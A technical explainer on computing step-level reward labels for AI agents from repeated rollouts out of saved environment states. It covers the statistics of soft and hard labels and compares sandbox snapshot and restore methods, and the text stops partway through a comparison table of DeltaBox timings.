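# Labeling agent steps by Monte Carlo rollouts in resettable environments

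## What a step label is and why agent steps lack one

An AI agent is a language model that acts in turns. On each turn it reads something, such as a web page or the result of its last action, and then acts again, until it finishes the task or runs out of turns. Agents can browse websites, edit files and call tools, which are software functions that the model invokes by writing a name and arguments. Developers commonly train agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts many tasks and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the attempt, when a program checks whether the task succeeded.

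A step label is a number assigned to a single action in a task. One way to produce it is to save the environment just after the action, have an agent continue the task from that point many times, and take the share of continuations that succeed. Each continuation is a rollout, and the agent that runs it is the rollout policy. If 6 of 8 rollouts succeed, the label is 0.75. "Monte Carlo" refers to estimation by repeated random sampling. The method came from work on mathematics, where it needs only text. For agents, it needs an environment that can be reset to the saved state, and many of the environments agents work in cannot be.

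### A shopping agent

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated online store where an agent shops for about 1.18 million Amazon products, following some 12,000 instructions written by crowd workers. One instruction asks for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The agent types a query, opens a product from the results, perhaps reads the details and goes back, picks a color, and clicks the Buy button, which ends the attempt. Each query or click is a step, together with any reasoning the model wrote before it. This matches the definition of an agent's action in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025).

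After the purchase, a program compares the product with the instruction. It counts how many of the requested attributes and options the product has, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides by the total number of requests, including the price limit. Another factor lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. The sneaker instruction contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the color) and a price limit, so the right shoe in the wrong color scores 3/4. Only a score of 1 counts as success. A program or rule of this sort is called an outcome check.

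The environment state is everything outside the model that affects what happens next. In the simulated store, it is little more than the current page, but in a real store it would include the cart, the login cookie, the stock levels and the database of orders. The agent context is the text given to the model when it acts, which consists of the instruction, the model's past actions and their results. State and context overlap, but neither contains the other. A coupon can expire without any page showing it. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) describes servers used in training, where account balances change after transfers, calendar events persist and files accumulate edits, so the same tool call can work at one time and fail at another.

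### One result for twenty steps

Suppose the agent takes twenty steps and buys the shoe in the wrong color. It writes a sensible query, rejects three unsuitable products, finds the right one at step 16 and clicks the wrong color at step 17. The outcome check returns a failure but doesn't show that step 17 caused it.

Working out which actions caused an outcome is called credit assignment. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used training method, does little of this. It runs the agent several times on the same task, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and applies the difference to every token the model wrote in that run. The good query therefore gets the same penalty as the choice of the wrong color. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) says that agent runs take from 10 to more than 100 turns,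 and points out that a wrong tool call at turn 3 then gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

This corrects itself over enough runs, since good queries turn up more often in successes than in failures, but it takes many runs. For a run of 100 turns with a yes-or-no reward, Zhang estimates that the signal for each action is about 100 times weaker relative to the noise than in a single-turn task. That figure comes from a scaling argument, not a measurement, but it is hard to dispute that longer runs weaken the signal.

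*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a run's result misrepresents its steps. Experts marked as correct, neutral or incorrect every step of 1,000 agent runs from four existing sets of tasks.

| Task set | Kind of task | Correct steps in failed runs | Incorrect steps in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | questions that need several look-ups | 25.5% | 14.0% |
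| GAIA | web research | 27.1% | 12.4% |
| BFCL | multi-turn tool calls | 64.3% | 3.8% |
| τ²-Bench | long conversations with a user | 47.3% | 8.0% |

Copying a run's result onto its steps would therefore wrongly mark as incorrect a quarter of the steps in failed research runs and nearly two thirds in failed tool-calling runs. The table also makes failed runs look worse than they were, because Fan and colleagues mark every step that depends on an earlier mistake as incorrect until the agent corrects itself. One bad click can therefore lead to a string of incorrect steps.

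### Why people seldom label agent steps

People can label steps by hand, but the work is slow. In *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of computer-use runs, judging only whether each whole run succeeded took roughly 800 hours, including checking. Labeling steps requires more of annotators. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), ten graduate students read the instruction, the full action history and the screenshots. For each failed run, they marked the step that caused the failure separately from the step at which the agent first recognized it. The shopping agent might cause the failure at step 17 and recognize it only at the order confirmation, or never. The labeling tools are also poor. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) complain in *Annotrace* that researchers build new throwaway labeling software for each study of agent failures, because ordinary annotation tools have no way to represent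 a tool call.

It is also often unclear whether a step is correct. If the agent opens a product page and finds that the soles are hard, opening the page was reasonable but got the agent no closer to a purchase. Fan and colleagues introduced their neutral label for such cases. They still found so much ambiguity in pilot studies that they gave the annotators official solutions and the opinions of three language models to consult. With that help, two experts labeling independently agreed on 89.1% of 8,509 steps. The reference opinions could have pulled both experts the same way, but the final labels matched those of any one model only 67 to 72% of the time, which suggests that the experts did not simply copy. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), crediting Xi and colleagues (2025), states that the correctness of an agent's action is not clear-cut and that one has to estimate it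 from what eventually happens.

### Where the labels came from

Step labels began in mathematics, where they were also first made by hand. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first major mistake in model-written solutions to grade-school problems. A major mistake was either a false statement or a step that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. This produced 9,856 labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers used people because they had no reliable program for judging an intermediate step.

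Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for harder problems on a far larger scale in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, roughly a hundred times what Fan and colleagues later collected for agents. They used the labels to train a process reward model, which predicts the label of a step it has not seen. Given many candidate solutions to a problem, this model picked a correct one more often than a model trained only on final answers.

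The second half of Uesato's definition already concerns whether the right answer can still be reached. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) turned that into a procedure without annotators. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they had a second model, the "completer", finish the solution eight times from that step, and they compared the results with the known answer. They labeled about 440,000 solutions this way. Training Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with rewards from the resulting process reward model raised its accuracy on grade-school math problems from 77.9% to 84.1%. A reward model for whole solutions raised it to 81.8%, so step labels account for only part of the gain.

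Replacing annotators with a completer saved wages and also changed what the label measures. An annotator judges whether a step is right, while a completer's success rate estimates how often a particular model will succeed after that step, so it depends on the model as well as the step.

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) used the same idea during training in *VinePPO*, with no separate reward model. At each intermediate point in a solution, they fed the text so far back to the model, sampled several continuations and averaged the results. That average estimates the model's true chance of success from that point, which is called the point's value. They also found that most reasoning steps barely change this chance, so a few steps carry most of the information, at least in mathematics.

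This was practical because the state of a written solution is the text itself. Anyone can return to any point by pasting in the text up to that point, and only sampling the continuations takes computing time. Kazemnejad and colleagues stress how unusual this is. Gym, a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, can return a task to its beginning but not to a point in the middle.

### What deleting text leaves in place

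If we do the same with the shopping agent and cut its context back to step 16, the model will act as though it hasn't chosen a color yet, but a real store will still have the order for the wrong shoe.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for agents that write code. In early question-answering tasks, an agent could backtrack by dropping the end of its prompt. A coding agent deletes files with rm, installs packages with pip install and rewrites text with sed, and these changes stay on the disk whatever happens to the conversation. Programs the agent started also keep running. Fan and colleagues give another example, emails sent in error, which nobody can unsend.

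Rollouts from such a half-restored point give a wrong label with no sign of the error. The model has the context of step 16 while the environment is in the state of step 20. If the instruction was to buy exactly one pair, every rollout ends with two orders and fails, and step 16 gets a label of zero because of a purchase made after it.

Even careful statistics on recorded runs can't get around this in general. Zhang proves that a record of texts, actions and outcomes can leave open even whether an action helps or harms, and the proof can be adapted to a shopping agent. Suppose a coupon is active on half of all days, and no page shows whether it is active. The agent happens to apply it on exactly the active days, and every purchase succeeds. Two different stores could produce this record. In the first, applying the coupon never does harm, but leaving it out on an active day breaks the price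 limit. In the second, leaving it out never does harm, but applying an inactive coupon cancels the order. Applying the coupon raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points in the first store and lowers it by 50 in the second, and no analysis of the record can tell which store produced it. To tell them apart, one would have to return to the same day and try the other action.

### Resettable environments

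An environment is resettable when a program can repeatedly restore an equivalent copy of the state after any step. A copy is equivalent if each possible next action has the same chance of leading to each result as it had in the original state. The copies must also be separate, so that an order placed in one rollout does not appear in the next.

When the environment's state is restored, the agent's context must be restored too. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which returns to mid-run states in video games and physics simulations, saves the agent's recent observations with the simulator's state. In some of the simulations it also saves the random seed, because the seed determines where the target is.

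Being able to return to the starting state is a weaker property, but it is sometimes enough. Clicks and searches in WebShop always give the same result, so one can restart and repeat the recorded actions to reach the same state again, which is called replay. Where repeating the actions does not reliably reach the same state, one can instead restore a snapshot, a saved copy of the state.

Most live websites don't meet the definition. Eight rollouts that each end with a purchase on a real store would place eight real orders, and stock and prices would change in the meantime. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) rule out real sites as training environments because logins, rate limits and irreproducible states hinder a programmed reset. They built 94 imitation web applications instead. Each has an interface that lets a program inspect, replace or reset its state, and sessions are separate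 from one another.

Physical robots are harder to reset than software. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) observe that version control can restore a program but not a robot's surroundings, and that hardware has no equivalent of a saved state, so people have to engineer a reset routine for each experiment. In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) rule out estimating the chance of success from many rollouts per state on robots, "where we cannot reset at will", and instead train a classifier on past successes and failures. Simulated robots can be reset because a simulator's state is data that a program can save.

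In practice, rollout labels come from copies of the environments where agents will work, so their value depends partly on how well what an agent learns in a copy transfers to the original. The early evidence is fairly encouraging. Yao and colleagues ran agents trained in WebShop on amazon.com and ebay.com and found that they performed about as well as in the simulated store. Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two models on a mixture of their imitation applications and desktop software. On WebArena, a set of browser tasks outside the training data, success rose from 40.8% to 44.5% for the smaller model and from 54.0% to 56.0% for the larger. Both groups trained without step labels, so their results are evidence only about training in copies.

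## Computing a label from repeated continuations

In a resettable environment, a program can label a step of a recorded run with six operations:

1. Execute the action in the state where the agent originally took it.
2. Save the resulting environment state together with the agent context, which now includes the action and its result.
3. Restore N separate copies of both.
4. In each copy, let the rollout policy act until the task ends or the turns run out.
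5. Apply the outcome check to each copy and record 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.
6. Average the N results.

If R₁ is the result in the first copy, R₂ the result in the second and so on, then

label = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

*Watch Every Step! LLM Agent Learning via Iterative Step-Level Process Refinement* (Xiong, Song and colleagues, 2024) labeled agent steps this way in three environments: WebShop, ALFWorld (a text simulation of household chores), and a database that the agent queries to answer questions. Each step got five rollouts, except the last step of a run, which needs none because nothing follows it and its label is the run's result.

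### What the average estimates

The labeled action stays the same in every rollout, and only the steps after it vary. If the shopping agent clicks the wrong color, all N rollouts start after that click, with the mistake already made. The agent may notice and correct it in some of them.

The average therefore estimates Q(s,a), the chance of success if the agent takes action a in state s and the rollout policy acts from then on. The value of the state, V(s), is the chance of success if the policy chooses the action in s as well. It equals the average of Q(s,a) over the policy's possible actions, weighted by how often the policy takes each. If the program restored the state before the click and let the rollout policy choose again, it would estimate V(s), and every action tried in that state would get the same label.

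Published formulas can be unclear about whether the rollouts start before or after the action. Xiong and colleagues' formula samples the continuation from the history before the action, which, read literally, gives V(s). They must have kept the action fixed, though, because they later compare the labels of two actions taken from the same point. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *AgentPRM* that the rollouts start from the state the action leads to.

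As in mathematics, the label depends on the rollout policy. *ProAct* (2026) used a policy that picks actions at random, because its language model with 4 billion parameters took 3 to 6 seconds per step, too slow for repeated rollouts. The averages therefore estimate how well random actions would do from that point, which can differ greatly from how well the model would do.

In a random environment, a search might return products in a different order each time. Operation 2 saves only one of those orders, so the label depends partly on which order it saved. To average over the orders, the program has to restore the state before the search and run the search again in every copy. WebShop is not random in this way.

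Choudhury computes labels without restoring states. The agent makes many complete attempts, and the label is the average return over all recorded visits to the same state and action, with later rewards discounted by a constant factor per step. This works where attempts often pass through the same state. In a long browsing task, few attempts would share a state after the first turns, so many averages would come from a single run.

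### Soft and hard labels

There are two common ways to turn the results into a label, which *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls soft and hard estimation. A soft label is the average result, while a hard label is 1 if at least one rollout succeeds and 0 if they all fail.

If a step has a true success rate of 0.2 and we run five rollouts, all five fail with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and both labels are 0. Otherwise the hard label is 1, the same as for a step after which the agent always succeeds. The soft label is 0.2 in 41% of all cases, 0.4 in 20% and higher in 6%. Over many repetitions, the soft labels would average 0.2 and the hard labels about 0.67.

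More rollouts make this worse for hard labels. With 16 rollouts, the same step gets a hard label of 1 about 97% of the time, and a step with a true success rate of only 0.05 gets one 56% of the time. Hard labels are therefore reasonable for judging whether the policy can still succeed, but poor for estimating its chance of success.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied 3.17 million steps from visual reasoning problems, each with a hard label from 16 rollouts. Only 3.57% of the steps had the label 0. The researchers trained process reward models on different quarters of the data. Two quarters had similar shares of zeros, 11.0% and 12.6%, but the average success rate was 0.72 in the first and 0.60 in the second. The first produced the better model. The researchers attribute this to steps in the second quarter that were labeled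 correct even though only a few of their 16 rollouts succeeded. The quarters also differed in other ways, since the researchers had filled the first with solutions that mixed good and bad steps, but their explanation is consistent with the difference in success rates.

Soft labels can also mislead when N is small. Five failures out of five give a label of exactly 0, although a step with a true success rate of 0.45 would produce that result 5% of the time. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) describes an alternative for scoring moves in games. It starts with a Beta prior over the win rate, updates it with the recorded wins and losses, and uses the posterior mean as the score. With a uniform prior, s successes in N rollouts give (s + 1)/(N + 2), so no successes in five gives 0.14 and five in five gives 0.86. This avoids labels of exactly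 0 or 1 but pulls every label toward one half.

### Sampling error

Each rollout succeeds independently with the same probability p, so the number of successes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. From this, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* that the soft label is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated labelings is p. They also show that its variance, p(1 − p)/N, is the lowest any unbiased estimate can achieve from the same N results.

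The square root of the variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the label and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)

At p = 0.6, the standard error of the estimated success rate is about 0.22 for five rollouts, 0.17 for eight and 0.05 for 100. Halving it takes four times as many rollouts. It is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1, because nearly all rollouts then have the same outcome.

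An error of 0.22 may be acceptable for telling a good step from a hopeless one, but it is far too large for ranking two close actions. Suppose two actions have true success rates of 0.6 and 0.5, and each gets five rollouts. The better action gets the higher label only about half the time. The two tie in 24% of cases, and the worse action gets the higher label in 26%. With 100 rollouts each, the worse action still gets the higher label about 7% of the time. Each action needs nearly 200 rollouts for the gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors of the difference.

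Xiong and colleagues checked their WebShop labels against a separate score, which rates each page by how closely its best product matches the instruction. The labels and page scores ranked two actions from the same state in the same order for up to 82% of pairs, and using more than five rollouts improved agreement little. However, this check included only pairs whose labels differed by more than 0.35. The WebShop training pairs had to differ by only 0.01, along with a lower final reward for the worse run, so many of them were probably less reliable than the 82% suggests. The page score is also a heuristic, so some of the disagreements may come from errors in the score rather than in the labels.

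More rollouts reduce only the sampling error. Xie and colleagues found that labels for mathematical steps deviated from human judgments no matter how many rollouts were used, because the labels also depend on the model that runs the rollouts.

### Four steps of the shopping run

The table shows invented but plausible results for the failed shopping run from the previous section, with eight rollouts after each of the first three steps listed. The standard errors use the label in place of the unknown p.

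| Step | Action | Successful rollouts | Soft label | Hard label | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | types the query | 5 of 8 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.17 |
| 16 | opens the right shoe | 7 of 8 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.12 |
| 17 | clicks the wrong color | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 20 | clicks Buy | none needed | 0 | 0 | none |

The query gets a good label even though the run failed, as intended. The soft label drops by 0.63 between steps 16 and 17, which locates the error at the wrong click. The label after the click isn't 0 because in two rollouts the agent noticed the color and changed it before buying. After the purchase, it could no longer do so. The hard labels don't change at the click, so they place the error at the purchase.

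This reading of the drop has a theoretical justification. When the environment is deterministic and gives a reward only at the end, the label of step 16 estimates the value of the state in which the agent takes step 17. Xi and colleagues use this to show that the difference between successive labels estimates the advantage, Q(s,a) − V(s), which is how much better or worse the action is than what the policy does on average in that state. They call this difference progress.

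The difference between two noisy labels is noisier than either label. Here its standard error is about 0.19, and the drop is more than three times that. This would be convincing if we had suspected step 17 from the start, but it is less convincing if we picked the largest drop in a run of twenty steps. Even if no step did any harm and the true rate stayed at 0.5 throughout, a run of that length with eight rollouts per step would show a drop of 0.5 or more between two successive labels roughly half the time. It is therefore sensible to run fresh rollouts for the two steps on either side of the largest drop.

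The method can also fail because there is no drop to detect. In *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026) tested the method on agents that repair an emulated computer network with one shell command per turn. In this small network, a program can count exactly how many repairs remain after each command, so they knew which commands helped and which did harm. They took 102 commands by a mid-ranked agent, 83 helpful and 19 harmful, and ran four rollouts from the state before each command and four from the state after it.

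The difference in success rate was zero for 75 of the 102 commands, including all 19 harmful ones. For the other 27, its sign was right in 26 cases. With four rollouts the standard error can be as high as 0.25, but sampling error doesn't explain the zeros. Of the 102 starting states, 85 had a success rate of 0, 16 had a rate of 1, and only one had mixed results. If many of the true rates had been near 0.5, far more states would have had mixed results. By the time the agent issued these commands, it was nearly certain either to repair the network or to fail, so breaking one more thing rarely changed the result.

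### Graded rewards, turn limits and temperature

Xiong and colleagues averaged partial credit directly where the outcome check gives it, as in WebShop. Their database task also gives partial credit, based on the overlap between the records the agent returns and the correct ones, while ALFWorld gives only success or failure. The formula for the label is the same for both kinds of reward. The sampling error is the standard deviation of the rewards divided by the square root of N. For rewards between 0 and 1, this is never larger than the error from the binomial formula for the same mean.

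Partial credit changes the size of the drops. If all the unsuccessful rollouts after steps 16 and 17 end with the agent buying the right shoe in the wrong color, which earns 0.75, the graded labels are 0.97 and 0.81, and the drop shrinks from 0.63 to 0.16. The sampling error shrinks by the same factor, so the drop is just as easy to detect, but a fixed threshold that works for one kind of reward will not work for the other. Xiong and colleagues set a different threshold for each environment. In ALFWorld, one action had to score more than 0.5 higher than another, which with five rollouts means at least three more successes.

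A rollout should get only the turns the agent had left in the original run. If the shopping agent may take 25 turns, a rollout that starts after step 16 should get 9, because a fresh 25 would make the label too high for the agent's actual situation. Yu, Mu and Zhang (2026), in *TSBPO*, keep the original deadline for every continuation, and Labarta and colleagues define the value of a state as the chance of repairing the network within the remaining turns. With such a limit, a harmless action, such as reading a product's reviews, can lower the label just by using up a turn, and this effect is largest near the end of a run.

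The agent can also run out of context. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for software-engineering agents, starts continuations only from points that leave a set amount of room in the context. It also launches a few more continuations than it needs and keeps the first ones to finish. This is a sensible way to keep expensive hardware busy, but it could bias labels. If the agent tends to succeed early and give up late, the fastest rollouts succeed more often than the rest, so their average is too high.

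Rollouts also have to differ from one another. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its next word. At zero, the model always picks the most likely word, so in a deterministic environment all N rollouts would be the same and the label could only be 0 or 1, however large N was. Xiong and colleagues set the temperature to 1 for the rollouts, while Labarta and colleagues kept the original runs' setting of 0.7. A model may succeed more often at one temperature than at another, so keeping the original setting has the advantage that the label describes the agent as it actually ran.

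### Getting more from the same number of rollouts

The average of N results is the most precise unbiased estimate those results alone can give, so improving on it requires other information or moving rollouts to where they help more.

Sun and colleagues take the first route, in mathematics. Their labels come from eight rollouts per step, and the rollouts that start after the next step also contain information about the current one. If the policy chose the next step, the value after that step equals, on average, the value before it. A weighted average of the two steps' labels is therefore still unbiased, and with suitable weights it has lower variance. In a simulation, eight rollouts with this mixing were about as precise as ten without it. Training on the mixed labels raised the accuracy of a process reward model built on DeepSeek-Math from 23.6% to 25.8% when it picked among 32 solutions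 to each problem, but the accuracy of one built on Qwen2.5-Math stayed at 29.0%.

Mixing makes it harder to find errors in a particular run, because the next step is a single draw from the policy and may be the mistake. Giving the label of step 17 a weight of 10% would lower the label of step 16 from 0.88 to 0.81 and shrink the drop between them. If a person or a stronger agent produced the recorded run, the next step isn't drawn from the rollout policy, so the mixture is biased.

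The other route is to vary N from step to step. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025), also on mathematics, starts with six rollouts per step and adds more, up to 32, while the estimate remains uncertain. Steps with success rates between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, and steps below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about 7. Earlier work had used 16 for every step. The varied counts make the estimates almost equally precise. The standard error is about 0.11 both for 20 rollouts at p = 0.5 and for 7 rollouts at p = 0.1, whereas with 16 rollouts it is 0.13 at p = 0.5 and 0.08 at p = 0.1.

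Ma and colleagues also sort the rollouts into three clusters by length and the model's confidence, and use the clusters to decide whether to continue. The clusters don't otherwise affect the label, because the final formula weights each cluster by its number of rollouts, which gives the plain success rate over all rollouts.

Stopping early can bias a label, because the decision to stop depends on the results so far. If a step's true success rate is 0.2, its first six rollouts all fail 26% of the time, and a rule that stops there labels the step 0. An extreme case is stopping at the first success. This is harmless for hard labels, because one success is enough to make the label positive, and it takes fewer than two rollouts on average when the true rate is 0.6. But the observed success rate would average about 0.77 instead of 0.6.

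*Early Verdicts, Better Budgets* (2026) applies a stopping rule to whole tasks. Training methods such as GRPO get no training signal from a group of attempts that all succeed or all fail, so the rule uses a Beta distribution to predict whether a group will include both successes and failures, and stops the group when that becomes unlikely. If all success rates are equally likely beforehand, a group of eight has a 44% chance of including both after it starts with four failures, and a 22% chance after six. The same calculation would work for rollouts from a saved state.

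Yu and colleagues do something similar for states in the middle of a run in WebShop and ALFWorld. For each state from which every recorded attempt has ended the same way, they predict the probability q that a new continuation would end the other way. The chance that k continuations include at least one such result is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ. Each state chosen for new continuations gets at least four. At q = 0.2, four continuations give a 59% chance, and four more add only 24 points, so it is usually better to run the second four from another state. The method is designed to find contrasting outcomes for training, and it runs no more continuations from states with mixed results, even though those states need the most continuations for a precise label.

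## Saving and restoring a sandbox

A rollout label is valid only if the restored copies are equivalent to the state the agent reached, and running more rollouts can't correct for an inaccurate copy. Agents that run commands and edit files usually work in a sandbox, an isolated set of files and running programs on a larger computer. Methods of saving a sandbox differ in speed and, more importantly for labels, in how much of the state they save.

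### The condition for a valid label

He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, write this equivalence as a formula, for a training method that continues tasks from saved states. Let snap be the operation that saves a state and rest the operation that restores it. For every state s that the agent reaches, every action a and every next state s′, they require

P(s′ | rest(snap(s)), a) = P(s′ | s, a)

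where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′. The copy may therefore differ from the original in ways that never affect the task, such as the numbers that the operating system gives to processes. The researchers assume that typical sandboxes meet this condition. For software-engineering tasks they save only a container's files, so there the assumption holds only if no program that matters is still running when they take the snapshot.

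*SPROUT* restores the agent context and the environment together, and only at the boundary between two turns, so that they match. In one turn, a model may write several tool calls, for example to edit a file, install a package and run the tests. After the edit, the environment has changed, but the model has already written the other two calls and has seen no results, so there is no context from which it could choose what to do next. A boundary is usable if the program saved the files after the turn's last call finished and can recover the conversation up to and including that turn's results. Rollouts from such boundaries can label the turn as a whole, but not each call within it.

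### How a partial restore changes a label

Suppose the task is to raise every price in a file by 10%, and the agent works in a Python session that stays open between turns. At step 8 it loads the file into the session, and at step 9 it multiplies the prices by 1.1 and saves them. To label step 8, we run 8 rollouts from the state after it. If that state is restored correctly, the agent raises and saves the prices in 6 rollouts and gives up without changing anything in the other 2, so the label should be 0.75. The table shows what happens to a price that started at 100.

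| Restored to step 8 | Price in file | Price in session | File after raising and saving | File after giving up | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| file and session | 100 | 100 | 110 (success) | 100 (failure) | 0.75 |
| file only | 100 | 110 | 121 (failure) | 100 (failure) | 0 |
| session only | 110 | 100 | 110 (success) | 110 (success) | 1 |

If the program restores only the file, the session still holds the raised prices and the agent raises them again. If only the session is restored, the file already contains the right answer, so the rollout succeeds even if the agent gives up. The file and the session held the same prices at every turn boundary of the original run, so both wrong labels describe a state that the agent never reached.

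Restoring the file but opening a new session is a milder error. The context shows that the agent has loaded the prices, but the new session is empty, so the next command fails. A capable agent would lose a turn reloading the file, but a weak one might not recover.

Dong and colleagues say that the first error, restoring only the files, is common in practice. Many agent frameworks control the sandbox through a program that keeps running inside it, and undoing the file edits does not restore that program's memory.

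Faults that affect only some restores are harder to notice. If a share f of the copies have a fault that always leads to failure, the expected label for a step with true success rate p falls to (1 − f)p. With f = 0.2 and p = 0.75, the label averages 0.6. If the fault occurs only after the agent has started a server, the step that started the server will look harmful.

### What each method saves

The table lists the main methods, with times from Dong and colleagues. The times for process dumps and forks are averages from their tests on coding tasks, and the others are typical ranges.

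| Method | Saves | Leaves out | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a folder | files in the folder | other files, running programs | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| Git | the project's tracked files | other files, running programs | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
| Docker commit and restart | the container's files | running programs | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Copy-on-write disk snapshot | files | running programs | 10–100 ms | 10 ms–1 s |
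| Process dump (CRIU) | running programs and their memory | files | 349 ms | 103 ms |
| Fork | one program's memory | its other threads, files | 8.9 ms | 1.3 ms |
| Virtual machine snapshot (Firecracker) | the whole machine's memory | its disk | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |

Copying is the simplest method, but it takes longer as the amount of data grows. *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full copy of a sandbox's files took 5.2 seconds for a 42 MB starting image and 53 seconds for one of 5.8 GB.

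Git, the version-control program that most software projects use, stores changes compactly but only for the files it tracks. When an agent installs a package, the new files are usually written outside the project or in folders that Git ignores. In *Fork, Explore, Commit*, Wang and Zheng (2026) similarly object that coding tools that save snapshots of individual files miss the changes made by shell commands such as npm install, which can write thousands of files.

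A container is a group of programs with its own view of the file system. Docker, the best-known container software, builds that view from layers, and its commit command saves all changed files, including packages installed outside the project, as a new layer. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual way to copy a container is to stop, commit and relaunch it, which discards everything in memory. *SPROUT* adds that there is a hard limit on how many layers can be stacked, which is a problem if every step adds one. Saving a Docker container took He and colleagues 1.9 seconds on software-engineering tasks. Snapshots took 42 milliseconds in WebShop and 138 in ALFWorld, where the state is a set of Python objects.

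With copy-on-write, all copies of a sandbox read the same saved files, and the system makes a private copy of a file only when a program first writes to it. Wang and Zheng's BranchFS file system works this way. Each branch starts with an empty folder for its changes. To read a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own folder, then in those of its ancestors, and finally among the original files. It records each deletion with a marker so that the deleted file doesn't reappear.

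Creating a branch in BranchFS took about 0.3 milliseconds, whether there were 100 files or 10,000, but that figure covers only the internal operation. Yu and colleagues timed a fork with BranchFS at 266 to 280 milliseconds, about twice as long as with their own system. Wang and Zheng designed BranchFS to keep only one branch, so committing one invalidates its siblings. A labeling program should therefore never commit, but it can run the outcome check inside each branch and then discard the branch.

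CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace) saves a group of running programs to disk, including their threads, process numbers, open files and memory, and later rebuilds them. It records which files were open but doesn't save the rest of the disk, so it needs a file snapshot taken at the same moment. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that pairs CRIU with snapshots from ZFS, a copy-on-write file system. According to Guo and colleagues, restoring with CRIU requires elevated privileges, which users of shared computers often lack, and each restored copy uses the full amount of memory.

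Forking is the standard Unix way to duplicate a running program. The duplicate shares the original's memory through copy-on-write, so even a large program forks almost instantly. But a fork copies only the thread that calls it, so the duplicate of a multithreaded program may hang waiting for a lock held by a thread that wasn't copied. The original must also stay in memory as long as more copies may be needed.

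Guo and colleagues extended forking to a whole container. Their system runs on gVisor, a program that imitates the Linux kernel, so it can duplicate the list of processes, the open files and the memory maps as data. In a test on a chip-design tool, copying a live session took 1.03 seconds, while saving the tool's state to disk and loading it into a new process took 86.5 seconds. After some editing, six copies used 12.2 GB of memory, compared with 27.9 GB without sharing.

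They say the time a fork takes is largely independent of memory size. On a larger design, however, it rose to 3.0 seconds while the tool's memory grew only from 5.0 to 8.8 GB, so the bookkeeping data that they say accounts for most of the time must grow with the design. *TClone* (2026) describes forking for containers that hold a complete desktop, including the state of its graphical interface.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, so a snapshot of its memory includes every program running inside. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, does not include the disk in its snapshots, so the disk must be saved separately and match the saved memory. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), E2B, a cloud sandbox service built on Firecracker, briefly pauses the sandbox, saves its files and memory together, and lets it continue. The same snapshot can then start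 many sandboxes, as rollouts require. The drawback is that snapshots are large, because they also include memory unrelated to the task.

### DeltaBox

Dong and colleagues measured how much each step changes in tree searches on coding tasks, where the agent tries actions from one state and then returns to whichever state looks most promising. On average, a step changed 12.2% of the process memory and about 0.005% of the file data. Their system, DeltaBox, therefore saves only the changes, and it saves files and memory together.

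Saving a state works as follows:

1. The agent's worker program finishes its action and waits for the language model's next reply, so no file is half-written.
2. The worker forks, and the duplicate stays frozen as a template.
3. DeltaBox makes the current top layer of files read-only and puts an empty layer above it for later changes.
4. CRIU writes the changes in memory to disk in the background, as a backup.
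5. DeltaBox registers the files and memory as one checkpoint, which is unavailable until then.

DeltaBox restores the state by ending the current worker, switching the file layers back and forking the template. The new worker gets no command until both the switch and the fork have finished, so it can't act on mismatched files.

Linux's standard layered file system, overlayfs, fixes its layers when it starts, and changing them requires closing every open file. Dong and colleagues modified overlayfs so that the layers can change while programs run. If a program has a file open from before the switch, the system looks the file up again in the new layers the next time the program accesses it. When a program edits a large file, DeltaBox copies only the 4 KB blocks that the program overwrites.

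A fork would also break the network connections and background threads that the Python libraries for calling language models keep open. The researchers moved these libraries into a separate program, which exchanges short messages with the worker.

They compared DeltaBox with five alternatives on recorded searches:

| Method | Mean time to save | Mean time to restore |
|---|---|---|
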